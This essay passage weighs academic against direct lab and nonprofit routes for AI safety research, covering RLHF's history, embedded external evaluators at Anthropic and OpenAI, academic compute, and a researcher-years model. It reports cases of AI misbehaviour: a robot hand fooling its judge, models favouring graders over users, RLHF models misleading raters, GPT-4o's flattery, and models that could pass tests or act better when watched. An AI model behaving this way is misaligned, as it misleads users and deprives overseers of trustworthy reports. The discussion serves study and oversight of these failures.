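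The team also tried tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match agents that could see the score. Results on seven Atari games were more uneven, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game, it beat a standard agent trained on the real score, because the human judges gave credit for any progress toward overtaking a car.

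The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost only about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25.

The method's main weakness appeared in these first experiments. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it hit the ball back and forth forever. OpenAI's announcement of the work described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to fool the human judge by hovering between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

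### What the method owed to universities

Most of the method's components came from university research. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag in France, who had trained agents from people's preferences in 2012 and 2014. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State University had already used comparisons of short stretches of behavior, though in their experiments a program answered in place of a person. At the University of Texas, Bradley Knox had built a system that learned a reward function from a human trainer. The formula for turning scores into predicted choices dates from 1952.

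Berkeley researchers also contributed. In 2000, Russell and Andrew Ng published an early algorithm for inferring a reward function from behavior. A Berkeley team that included Pieter Abbeel, later one of the center's founding professors, developed the algorithm that trained the simulated robots. The 2017 paper describes its method as a special case of the center's assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. But that remark comes in a survey of related work, after the researchers had named Akrour's papers as the model for their algorithm, so assistance games were probably more a parallel to RLHF than a source of it.

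The company researchers scaled the method up to harder tasks. Akrour's team had worked on problems with at most four moving parts or a small set of possible states, and had described the important features by hand. Christiano's team used deep networks that learned from raw screen images, on tasks that took far more practice. They needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's team but less than ten times as much human effort, because a short clip takes only a few seconds to judge.

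### From robots to ChatGPT

OpenAI researchers next tried the method on language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people compare pieces of text instead of video clips. In one training run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, much as in Carey's imagined example of a faulty assistance game. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

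The first big commercial result was InstructGPT. OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned to continue text rather than answer requests. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) changed this in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers provided 36 comparisons for training a reward model. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

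Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its business customers in January 2022. Ten months later it released ChatGPT, which it trained in nearly the same way, with people writing both sides of sample conversations.

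### Why OpenAI adopted it so quickly

InstructGPT models became the default in January 2022, four and a half years after the backflip paper. Little of that time was spent persuading the company. Customers had already been trying the models for more than a year before the change.

The method reached products partly because its inventors worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper, so adoption didn't depend on someone else reading about the method and convincing a manager to try it. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who also worked on the 2017 paper, took the method to Anthropic, which they helped found in 2021. The company described its own assistant trained with RLHF in April 2022.

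OpenAI's researchers also had full access to GPT-3. The company never released the model's parameters, so a university group could send it prompts but couldn't have trained it with human feedback in this way. OpenAI's team could also use customers' prompts, which showed what people wanted from the model.

Above all, RLHF made a better product with very little extra computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The essay's scenario, in which the industry was unwilling to pay 10% more for an aligned model, involved a method with no other advantages. RLHF let a company please its customers with a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, so even a company that dismissed Russell's warnings would have wanted to use it.

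### Training from feedback since ChatGPT

Developers soon relied less on human judgments. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a model compares two answers using a written principle, and its choices replace human judgments about harm. In 2023 a Stanford group introduced direct preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models in 2024. Universities thus kept contributing to the technique after companies had adopted it, and a company could adopt a university's improvement when it was simpler than the company's existing method.

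Since late 2024, companies have also put much more effort into reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass tests. Human preferences are now one source of reward among several. The problem of the robot hand has returned in these larger training runs. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the nonprofit Apollo Research describes joint work with OpenAI which found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favor what the grader prefers over the user's instructions and over what OpenAI's leaders say they want.

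By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026).

### Whether RLHF made AI safer

Christiano made the best case for RLHF in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers could hardly work on the harder problems of alignment before they had put a basic solution into practice. The harder problem he had in mind was how to supervise AI whose work people can't judge, and the natural approach is to start with a system that learns from human judgment and then improve that judgment. He also thought that RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because developers could have made useful chatbots by training models to imitate good answers, and someone would eventually have tried learning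 from comparisons. Holding RLHF back might have hidden how capable models already were and led to a more sudden jump later.

The case against RLHF is that it fixed the faults that were holding back sales. GPT-3 was powerful but awkward to use. Once RLHF made it do what customers asked, investment and competition grew quickly, and AI developed faster than research on controlling it. RLHF also trains models to produce what people approve of, so the faults that remain are the ones people don't notice. This case applies Krueger's argument, that partial progress on alignment can increase the danger, to an actual product.

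InstructGPT's test results offer some support to each side. On tasks that required answers based only on the provided text, it made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). When prompted to be respectful, it produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. But it showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias, and when prompted to produce toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training had made it follow instructions more closely, which is safer only when the instructions are harmless.

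A later experiment supports the critics more directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), including He He and Sam Bowman of the NYU group, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were right. After RLHF, the model's answers were more convincing but not correct more often, even though nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming tasks. The judges might have caught more errors with more time, but companies also have to collect ratings quickly and cheaply.

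Christiano could accept this result, since he had defended RLHF as a first step and never as a complete solution. But it weakens the argument that the good behavior of today's chatbots is evidence that a much more capable system would be safe, because RLHF works only as well as its judges. Christiano's claim about speed is harder to test. InstructGPT's raters preferred models trained on comparisons between answers over models trained only to imitate good answers, so imitation was not a perfect substitute. But ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model than GPT-3 and a free public website, and no one can say how much RLHF, the model and the website each contributed to its success.

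### Nonprofits that examine companies' models

A nonprofit that doesn't build frontier models can't apply a training method to one itself, so its direct route is to look for faults in a company's systems, report them and hope the company acts. For several years this mostly meant testing a model shortly before its release. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has used such tests since it launched GPT-4 in 2023.

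Testing a model only at the end of development misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company uses its models internally long before the public sees them, and that a misaligned model could do serious harm then, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends heavily on the company's own precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, which evaluators can't check by sending prompts to a finished system. The system may also behave better if it can tell that someone is testing it.

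METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was based on something closer to an inspection. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, but the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

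Anthropic was the first to keep its promise. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it explained that it can't make all its safety evidence public, because some would help malicious users and some is commercially valuable. It would therefore let outsiders see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

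OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organizations, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are narrower, and OpenAI can ask for a delay in publication as well as redactions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the nonprofit Transluce details its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

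| Evaluator | What it gets to examine | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, on nearly the same terms as the company's own risk assessors | Anthropic can require redactions but can't block a report |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of the model, test results and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities, but only for that run and within the agreed access |
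| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, with their unedited reasoning, and selected alignment tests; six weeks | OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, can request redactions, and bars results about models it uses only internally |

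The fourth organization, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

Apollo's staff can talk to OpenAI employees but can't publish what they learn that way unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce can also disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

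### What companies can keep out of print

METR's first reports from inside Anthropic came out on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit, might have left out this second finding if it had feared losing its access.

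The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less reassuring. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, since faster competitors would make the race worse, but a company that cared only about its lead would say the same. Readers can see METR's conclusions and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning, which METR called uncertain because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

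Companies have more control over papers by their own staff. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. One manager told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems. The former OpenAI employee who spoke to Transformer described similar checks at OpenAI. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying the release of generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months.

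Such reviews distort the public record even when every published sentence is true. If a company releases ten sound studies that reflect well on its models and shelves two that don't, readers will think too well of the models. Secrecy can also slow the spread of methods that would help everyone. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training in detail in 2022, and other developers learned from it. A year later, the company left the details of GPT-4's training out of its report on the model, citing competition as well as safety.

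### When customers prefer the less safe model

RLHF spread because it served both safety and profit, but the two sometimes conflict. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using thumbs-up ratings from users as part of the reward. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had felt something was off, but it had released the update anyway because users in trials liked it. It withdrew the update within days, which shows that a developer can correct a fault quickly once the public notices it. But if a model misled users so well that they stayed happy, they wouldn't complain, and they would rate it highly.

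### Access that depends on consent

In early December 2026, less than a month after OpenAI announced its pilot assessments, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training." OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterization of the initial access and an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both, along with a memo from the nonprofit Nightingale, which judged the access on offer too limited to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also reported that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

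Apollo could complain more easily than an employee could, but it can't compel OpenAI to give it access to anything, and if it quits, OpenAI still has three other assessors. Anthropic's more generous arrangement has the same weakness. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no power that Anthropic can't take back. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Under the standards accountants follow, METR might have to decline the work.

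METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the company, but it does not answer the point about power. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the arrangements "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions about developing models.

Inspectors with full legal powers would still face a problem that Cotra raised in September. Companies don't yet make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model that does well on a company's alignment tests may have learned to be safe, or it may have learned only to pass them.

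## How the academic route compares with the direct route

Safety ideas have mostly reached products through people who already worked at the company. OpenAI and DeepMind staff developed RLHF, and the NYU paper on misleading explanations had four authors, two of whom worked at Anthropic. But employing researchers who have worked on an idea doesn't guarantee that a company will use it. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan worked on assistance games at Berkeley before they took senior safety jobs at Google DeepMind, and Google doesn't appear to use assistance games to train its models.

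The cases differ most in what a company had to do to adopt them. RLHF gave OpenAI a better product for very little extra computing. Checking whether a model's written reasoning is honest takes some staff time and may embarrass the company. Assistance games would have required a new way of training that nobody had shown to work on language models, and the restraint Krueger wants would mean giving up some products. Companies adopted RLHF within a few years and now run some of the checks, but they have mostly ignored assistance games and are still racing each other. So the direct route works best when safety is also profitable. Otherwise, someone outside the company has to press for safety, and a professor with no stake in the product can do that more freely than an employee.

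### Speed and access to models

Universities take years to train a researcher, but their researchers can complete a project in months. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) surveyed people who study large general-purpose models. Their projects lasted about five months on average and typically involved four people. Conference review adds at least three months, but researchers can post the paper online in the meantime. A lab team can be faster, because it can change a training run that went wrong without writing anything up.

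The bigger difference is access to information. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists information that only the companies have, such as records of users' conversations, reports of safety failures and internal test results. When companies work with academics, they typically restrict access heavily and require approval before publication.

AI companies have better access than universities to data on how AI is used, but they don't necessarily publish more about risky uses. Strauss and colleagues compared papers from five companies and six universities between 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with risky areas of actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. The companies may have studied these problems privately.

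### Computing power at universities

Most academics have very few GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which 85% of academic AI researchers had no budget for renting computing power from cloud companies. Even researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which has one of the largest academic clusters in the United States, can use only a small part of it at once (The Harvard Crimson, *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity*, 2026).

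| Who | GPUs available at once |
|---|---|
| Typical academic AI researcher in the 2024 survey | About 4 |
| One user of the Kempner cluster | Up to 16 |
| One account there, which several users may share | Up to 96 |
| The whole Kempner cluster | 1,144 |
| A frontier training run in 2025 | More than 100,000 |

Harvard is considering spending about $25 million, or around $22,000 per GPU, on a second cluster of roughly the same size. An institute director called demand at the university "essentially infinite."

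Governments have started to help researchers get computing power. A US pilot for a national AI resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Britain paid for two AI supercomputers, which 43 universities have used for 414 projects, according to Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026). But the faster of the two fell from 11th to 15th in the world rankings within a year, and a government-commissioned evaluation found early signs that limited capacity was holding back demand. In the United States, the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* concludes that hardware costs and the number of researchers who need computing are rising faster than public investment.

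The gap could widen a great deal during a single PhD. Allen and Taufer report that the computing used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. If that continued, the largest training runs would use about 20,000 times as much computing at the end of a six-year PhD as at the start.

How much this matters depends on the research question. The coin experiment and the NYU group's tests needed very little computing. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the general claim in its title on papers from leading language conferences. The 2025 survey of foundation model research found only a modest link between a team's number of GPUs and its citations, though the link with total processing speed was stronger. But studies like these count only research that teams had the resources to do. They miss projects that a team with four GPUs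 can't attempt, such as investigating how a model's goals change during months of reinforcement learning at a frontier lab.

### Independence and the ease of tracing effects

A professor doesn't need a company's permission to publish bad news about its products. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Academics also keep studying subjects that companies drop. By Strauss and colleagues' count, only academics still studied bias and ethics in generative AI. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the companies' narrower focus to the profit motive, and warns that universities may lack the resources to make up for it.

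Grants influence academics too. In the 2025 fiscal year, the National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Allen and Taufer argue that when promotion depends on winning grants, faculty may reasonably study what can get funded instead of what they think matters most. An alignment researcher may avoid this pressure by taking money from a private donor, but then has to consider the donor's priorities.

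The effects of direct work are usually easier to trace. The first RLHF paper and the InstructGPT paper have authors in common, and an evaluator can say what it found in a model and whether the company responded. Nobody can trace a change in a discipline's attitudes that way. But traceable effects aren't necessarily larger, and a donor who funds only traceable results will neglect work that acts slowly through many people. Secrecy can also hide the effects of direct work, since the public may never hear that a safety team persuaded a lab not to train a dangerous model.

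### Ten researchers on each route

A hypothetical example shows how much less research people might do during a PhD than in a full-time job. Suppose ten people want to do safety research. If they all take six-year PhDs and each does half as much research as a full-time researcher, together they complete 30 researcher-years of work, where a researcher-year is what one full-time researcher does in a year. If a lab or nonprofit instead hires them all at once and they work at full output from the first day, they complete 60 researcher-years in the same period.

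| | After 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD group | 10 × 4 × ½ = 20 | 10 × 6 × ½ + 10 × 4 = 70 | 10 × 6 × ½ + 10 × 14 = 170 |
| Direct group | 40 | 100 | 200 |

The PhD group is 30 researcher-years behind when it graduates, and it stays 30 behind for as long as everyone keeps working.

The PhD group can close the gap only through an advantage that comes after the PhD, most obviously teaching. Suppose two of the ten become professors, and each graduates one student a year from the end of year 14. By the end of year 20, each professor's first graduate has worked for six years, the second for five, and so on, for a total of 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 researcher-years. The two groups are level at the end of year 19, and by the end of year 20 the 42 researcher-years from both professors' graduates bring the PhD group's total to 212, compared with the direct group's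 200.

That lead of 12 is fragile. If the professors started work after year 8 and teaching took half their research time, it would disappear exactly (2 × ½ × 12 = 12). Other changes to the assumptions have larger effects. Each row below makes one change to the version with two professors, and gives the PhD group's total first:

| Change | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 against 100 | 212 against 200 |
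| Count the research that the professors' students do during their own PhDs, at half output | 73 against 100 | 269 against 200 |
| Half of the professors' graduates would have worked on safety anyway | 70 against 100 | 191 against 200 |
| The original ten are 25% more productive once they have PhDs | 80 against 100 | 247 against 200 |
| Five of the ten leave safety research when they graduate, but both professors stay | 50 against 100 | 142 against 200 |
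| The direct hires work at half output for their first two years | 70 against 90 | 212 against 190 |
| Two direct hires each train one newcomer a year from the end of year 4 | 70 against 142 | 212 against 472 |

The result depends most on how much time there is. After ten years, the direct group leads in every row. To catch up by then without help from students, the PhD graduates would have to be 75% more productive than people who had been doing the job since the start. After 20 years, being 21% more productive would be enough, and which group leads starts to depend on the other assumptions.

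The most powerful of those is who trains newcomers. MATS shows that people other than professors can do this, and a mentor outside a university can start much sooner. The last row overstates the direct group's contribution, since some of the newcomers would have found another way in and few would be fully trained after a short program. Even so, it shows that the benefits of teaching aren't unique to the academic route.

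### What forecasts of AI progress imply

A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 would finish in 2033. In the version with two professors, the professors' first students would graduate in 2041, and the PhD group would catch up with the direct group in 2046. Whether that is soon enough depends on when AI becomes able to do the research itself, or becomes so powerful that it is too late to fix any remaining safety problems.

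The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) suggests that the academic route has a reasonable amount of time. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who did unusually well in past forecasting contests, had a median of 2047.

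On these figures, the PhD group would probably catch up just in time. There is also roughly a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) that AGI arrives by 2039, before the professors have graduated any students.

But the panel's definition sets a high bar for this purpose, because AI could take over most safety research, or become dangerous, long before it outperforms top professionals in every office job. The panel's short-term forecasts may also have been too slow. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

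People who build AI expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and the American public. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of their current work, while only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of US adults. The survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026).

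If Anthropic's staff are right, a student who starts in 2027 will be halfway through a PhD when AI can do most of a lab employee's current job. By autumn 2030, the ten PhD students would have done 15 researcher-years, compared with 30 for the direct hires. Anthropic's staff know more than almost anyone about what the company's models can do, but people who expected slow progress would have been less likely to join, and the company benefits when others believe in its technology. Their forecast deserves some weight, and even a modest chance that it is right makes the early years of the calculation more important.

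### When AI does a share of the research

AI can change the value of researchers' training without replacing them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that 80% of the delays in sessions with the company's Claude model came from agents waiting for a person.

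Automating research with AI will probably make skilled people more valuable at first. If AI does 80% of a researcher's work, the researcher can in principle finish five times as much by focusing on the remaining 20%. Even if checking the AI's output takes half the week, the researcher still finishes two and a half times as much. Hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly look for autonomy and judgment over technical expertise, and a PhD is partly practice in judgment, since the student has to decide which questions are worth several years of work. Skilled people would become much less valuable once AI could do the last 20% as well. Someone who finishes a PhD in 2033 might graduate when judgment is most in demand, or just after AI becomes capable of it.

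Gains like this don't help the PhD group catch up if both groups get them. Suppose AI doubles everyone's output from year 7. After ten years the PhD group has done 110 researcher-years and the direct group 140, so the gap is still 30. Labs are likely to have more and better AI agents than universities, which would widen the gap.

It looks increasingly unrealistic, however, to assume that beginners can join a lab and be fully productive straight away. Junior people made up 27% of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 but only 9% in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of the company's report. About a third of its machine learning managers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI. The company tripled in size over the past year, so the number of junior hires probably fell less than their share. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws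 Doubt* (2026) says that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives for the report, as the company was reportedly close to listing on the stock market. Even so, a company has little obvious reason to invent a fall in its own junior hiring. If other labs also cut back on junior hiring, many people who would have chosen the direct route will have to train somewhere else first.

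### Whether academic incentives help

The calculation gives every researcher-year equal weight, and critics of academia would say this makes the academic route look better than it is. They fear that researchers who need publications will focus on producing papers and lose sight of the original danger.

*The role of academia in AI Safety* concedes that academics would pay a little too much attention to measurable problems, but says this would be an improvement because the field can hardly measure its progress at all. A critic replied that if the concrete problems are simplified too much, solving them will mislead people into thinking that alignment is easy. Some safety benchmarks mostly measure capability, which suggests that this can happen. But company researchers have as much reason as academics to like these benchmarks, since scores rise as models become more capable, even without safety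 work.

One participant proposed that the alignment community write its own equivalent of the ImageNet benchmark and leave academics to solve it. Another commenter, Steven, doubted that universities were better at solving well-defined problems. He cited mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the individual parts of a neural network do, and said most of its progress had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. The essay's author answered that if interpretability includes any method of explaining a model's output, some of the most important advances came from universities. Both claims can be true, since the second uses a much broader definition of the field.

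Steven and the author ended up fairly close. Steven suggested deciding where to do each project based on the people and the problem, and the author agreed. They still differed about how progress happens. Some people on Steven's side expected breakthroughs from a few exceptional thinkers, who would be drawn to alignment anyway and wouldn't need simplified problems. The author thought academia could make progress with many ordinary researchers, whereas the alignment community relied on a few very talented people and might produce a lot of nonsense if it grew.

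That is an argument for outside review, and there is some evidence that the field needs it. Transformer quotes a paper that compares studies of scheming AI with research on apes' use of language in the 1970s, when scientists saw what they hoped to see. The paper treats the risk as serious but raises the concern that a small group of overlapping researchers, who already expect AI to go rogue, will read too much into ambiguous behavior. A reviewer who doesn't share that expectation is more likely to ask for a control experiment.

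Conference review is an unreliable way to get such a reviewer. The work is unpaid, and so many reviewers have used ChatGPT for it that ICML added a rule condemning the practice to its ethics rules. The stronger argument for academia may be public trust. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. That trust matters much more to someone who wants governments to restrict AI than to a lab that only wants a better training method, because legislators will ask whether the warnings come from scientists or from a movement.

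### Leech's estimate of academia's contribution

In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, argued that people in the field were overlooking most of the academics who helped. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, he left out CHAI and similar groups and tried to count the useful work of everyone else, such as academics who study how to make systems robust or transparent for ordinary reasons.

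Leech started with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. To find the share of their work that helps with the long-term problem, he used this formula:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that aims at greater capability, and CS is the part of it that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share that aims directly at short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps to control much more advanced AI. Leech then assumed that this work was 80% less effective than research aimed explicitly at controlling such AI.

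As a made-up example, suppose C is 80%, CS is 10%, S is 5% and SL is 10%. Then SR is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.3%. With 90,000 academics, that is the equivalent of 1,170 people, or 234 after the 80% discount. One review of the explicit field found about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. On these numbers, academics who had never thought about alignment would have contributed about twice as much as the people who worked on it.

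But nobody knows the value of SL. If it is 1% instead of 10%, the estimate of 234 falls to 23. If short-term and long-term safety are different problems, the estimate falls to almost nothing. Leech admitted this, and said he was highly confident that academia's contribution was notable but had low confidence in his estimate. He later wrote that the argument was sound although the numbers were wrong.

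The best objection came from a commenter called Buck, who thought that alignment needs focused attention and that people working on other problems rarely help with its core problems. He guessed that explicit safety work had produced about 70% of the total value, which would raise the discount from 80% to about 96% with the made-up numbers above. He also noticed that Leech had listed nine relevant academic achievements over two decades, and two from the explicit field in a single year that seemed more important. Leech replied that the nine were just examples he had happened to come across.

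Another commenter, Vojta, was unsure whether ignorance of the larger danger reduced the value of someone's work by 10% or by 98%. If the loss is large, he argued, that is a reason to talk to academics, because changing their motives would make them far more useful. In the example, cutting the discount from 98% to 80% would raise academia's contribution tenfold without adding any researchers. This supports alignment centers better than Leech's argument from headcount, since the centers try to change what other academics aim at.

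Leech also predicted that academia would do more safety research over time, and the number of published safety papers has multiplied. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers from mainstream AI conferences and specialist ethics venues, and found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). About 97% of them appeared at the mainstream venues. Many conference papers have authors from companies, and some authors may have relabeled older kinds of work, so academics can't take credit for the whole increase. But universities do a large share of the research. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, the six universities produced 795 safety and reliability papers, and the five companies produced 383.

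### How the routes depend on each other

Judging by citations, the universities' papers seem to have less influence than their number implies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. Across all their research on generative AI, the companies averaged about 78 citations per paper and the universities 22. Similarly, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding.

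Companies also seem to influence university research more than the other way around. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that company researchers were more inclined than academics to cite work from their own sector. Papers that needed a lot of computing also cited academic work less. Safety research on the largest models needs a lot of computing, so this is a concern for the part of the academic route that relies on labs reading university papers.

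Labs still need universities to train researchers. Most safety researchers at companies and nonprofits learned to do research from a professor, and labs that hire fewer beginners will rely even more on others to train them. Yet each lab also gains by hiring professors. One lab can do this without noticeable harm, but if all labs do it, the supply of new PhDs will start to shrink about six years later.

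University researchers depend on AI companies for models and often for research problems. They can study a chatbot's dishonesty only after a company has built it, and they can study its effects on users only if the company releases data. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers structured access to records of how their systems behave in use, probably with some legal protection for companies that agree. Unless a law required this access, academics would still need the company's consent, as METR and Apollo Research do.

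Inspection also needs both kinds of work. An evaluator inside a lab can see the evidence but still lacks a reliable test for whether a model would try to escape. Developing one could take years and might produce nothing a company could use immediately, so the work fits better at a university than in a six-week assessment. Academics who don't work for any lab could also check the evaluators' methods. People with access to large models would then have to try the methods on them, because a test that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

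### Where the next researcher or dollar should go

Someone who can already do safety research and has a job offer that would let them do it should usually take the offer. The early years count most if AI progresses quickly, and a PhD student spends them in training. The case for taking the job is weaker if the company could stop them from publishing or reassign them to ordinary product work.

A PhD makes more sense for someone who has a real chance of becoming a professor, or who wants to study something that companies avoid and that doesn't need many GPUs. It also suits people who can't yet get a direct job, now that labs hire fewer beginners, although they would find out sooner from a short program whether they are good at the work. A student already in the fourth or fifth year would gain only a year or two of full-time work by leaving, which may not be worth giving up the chance of a professorship.

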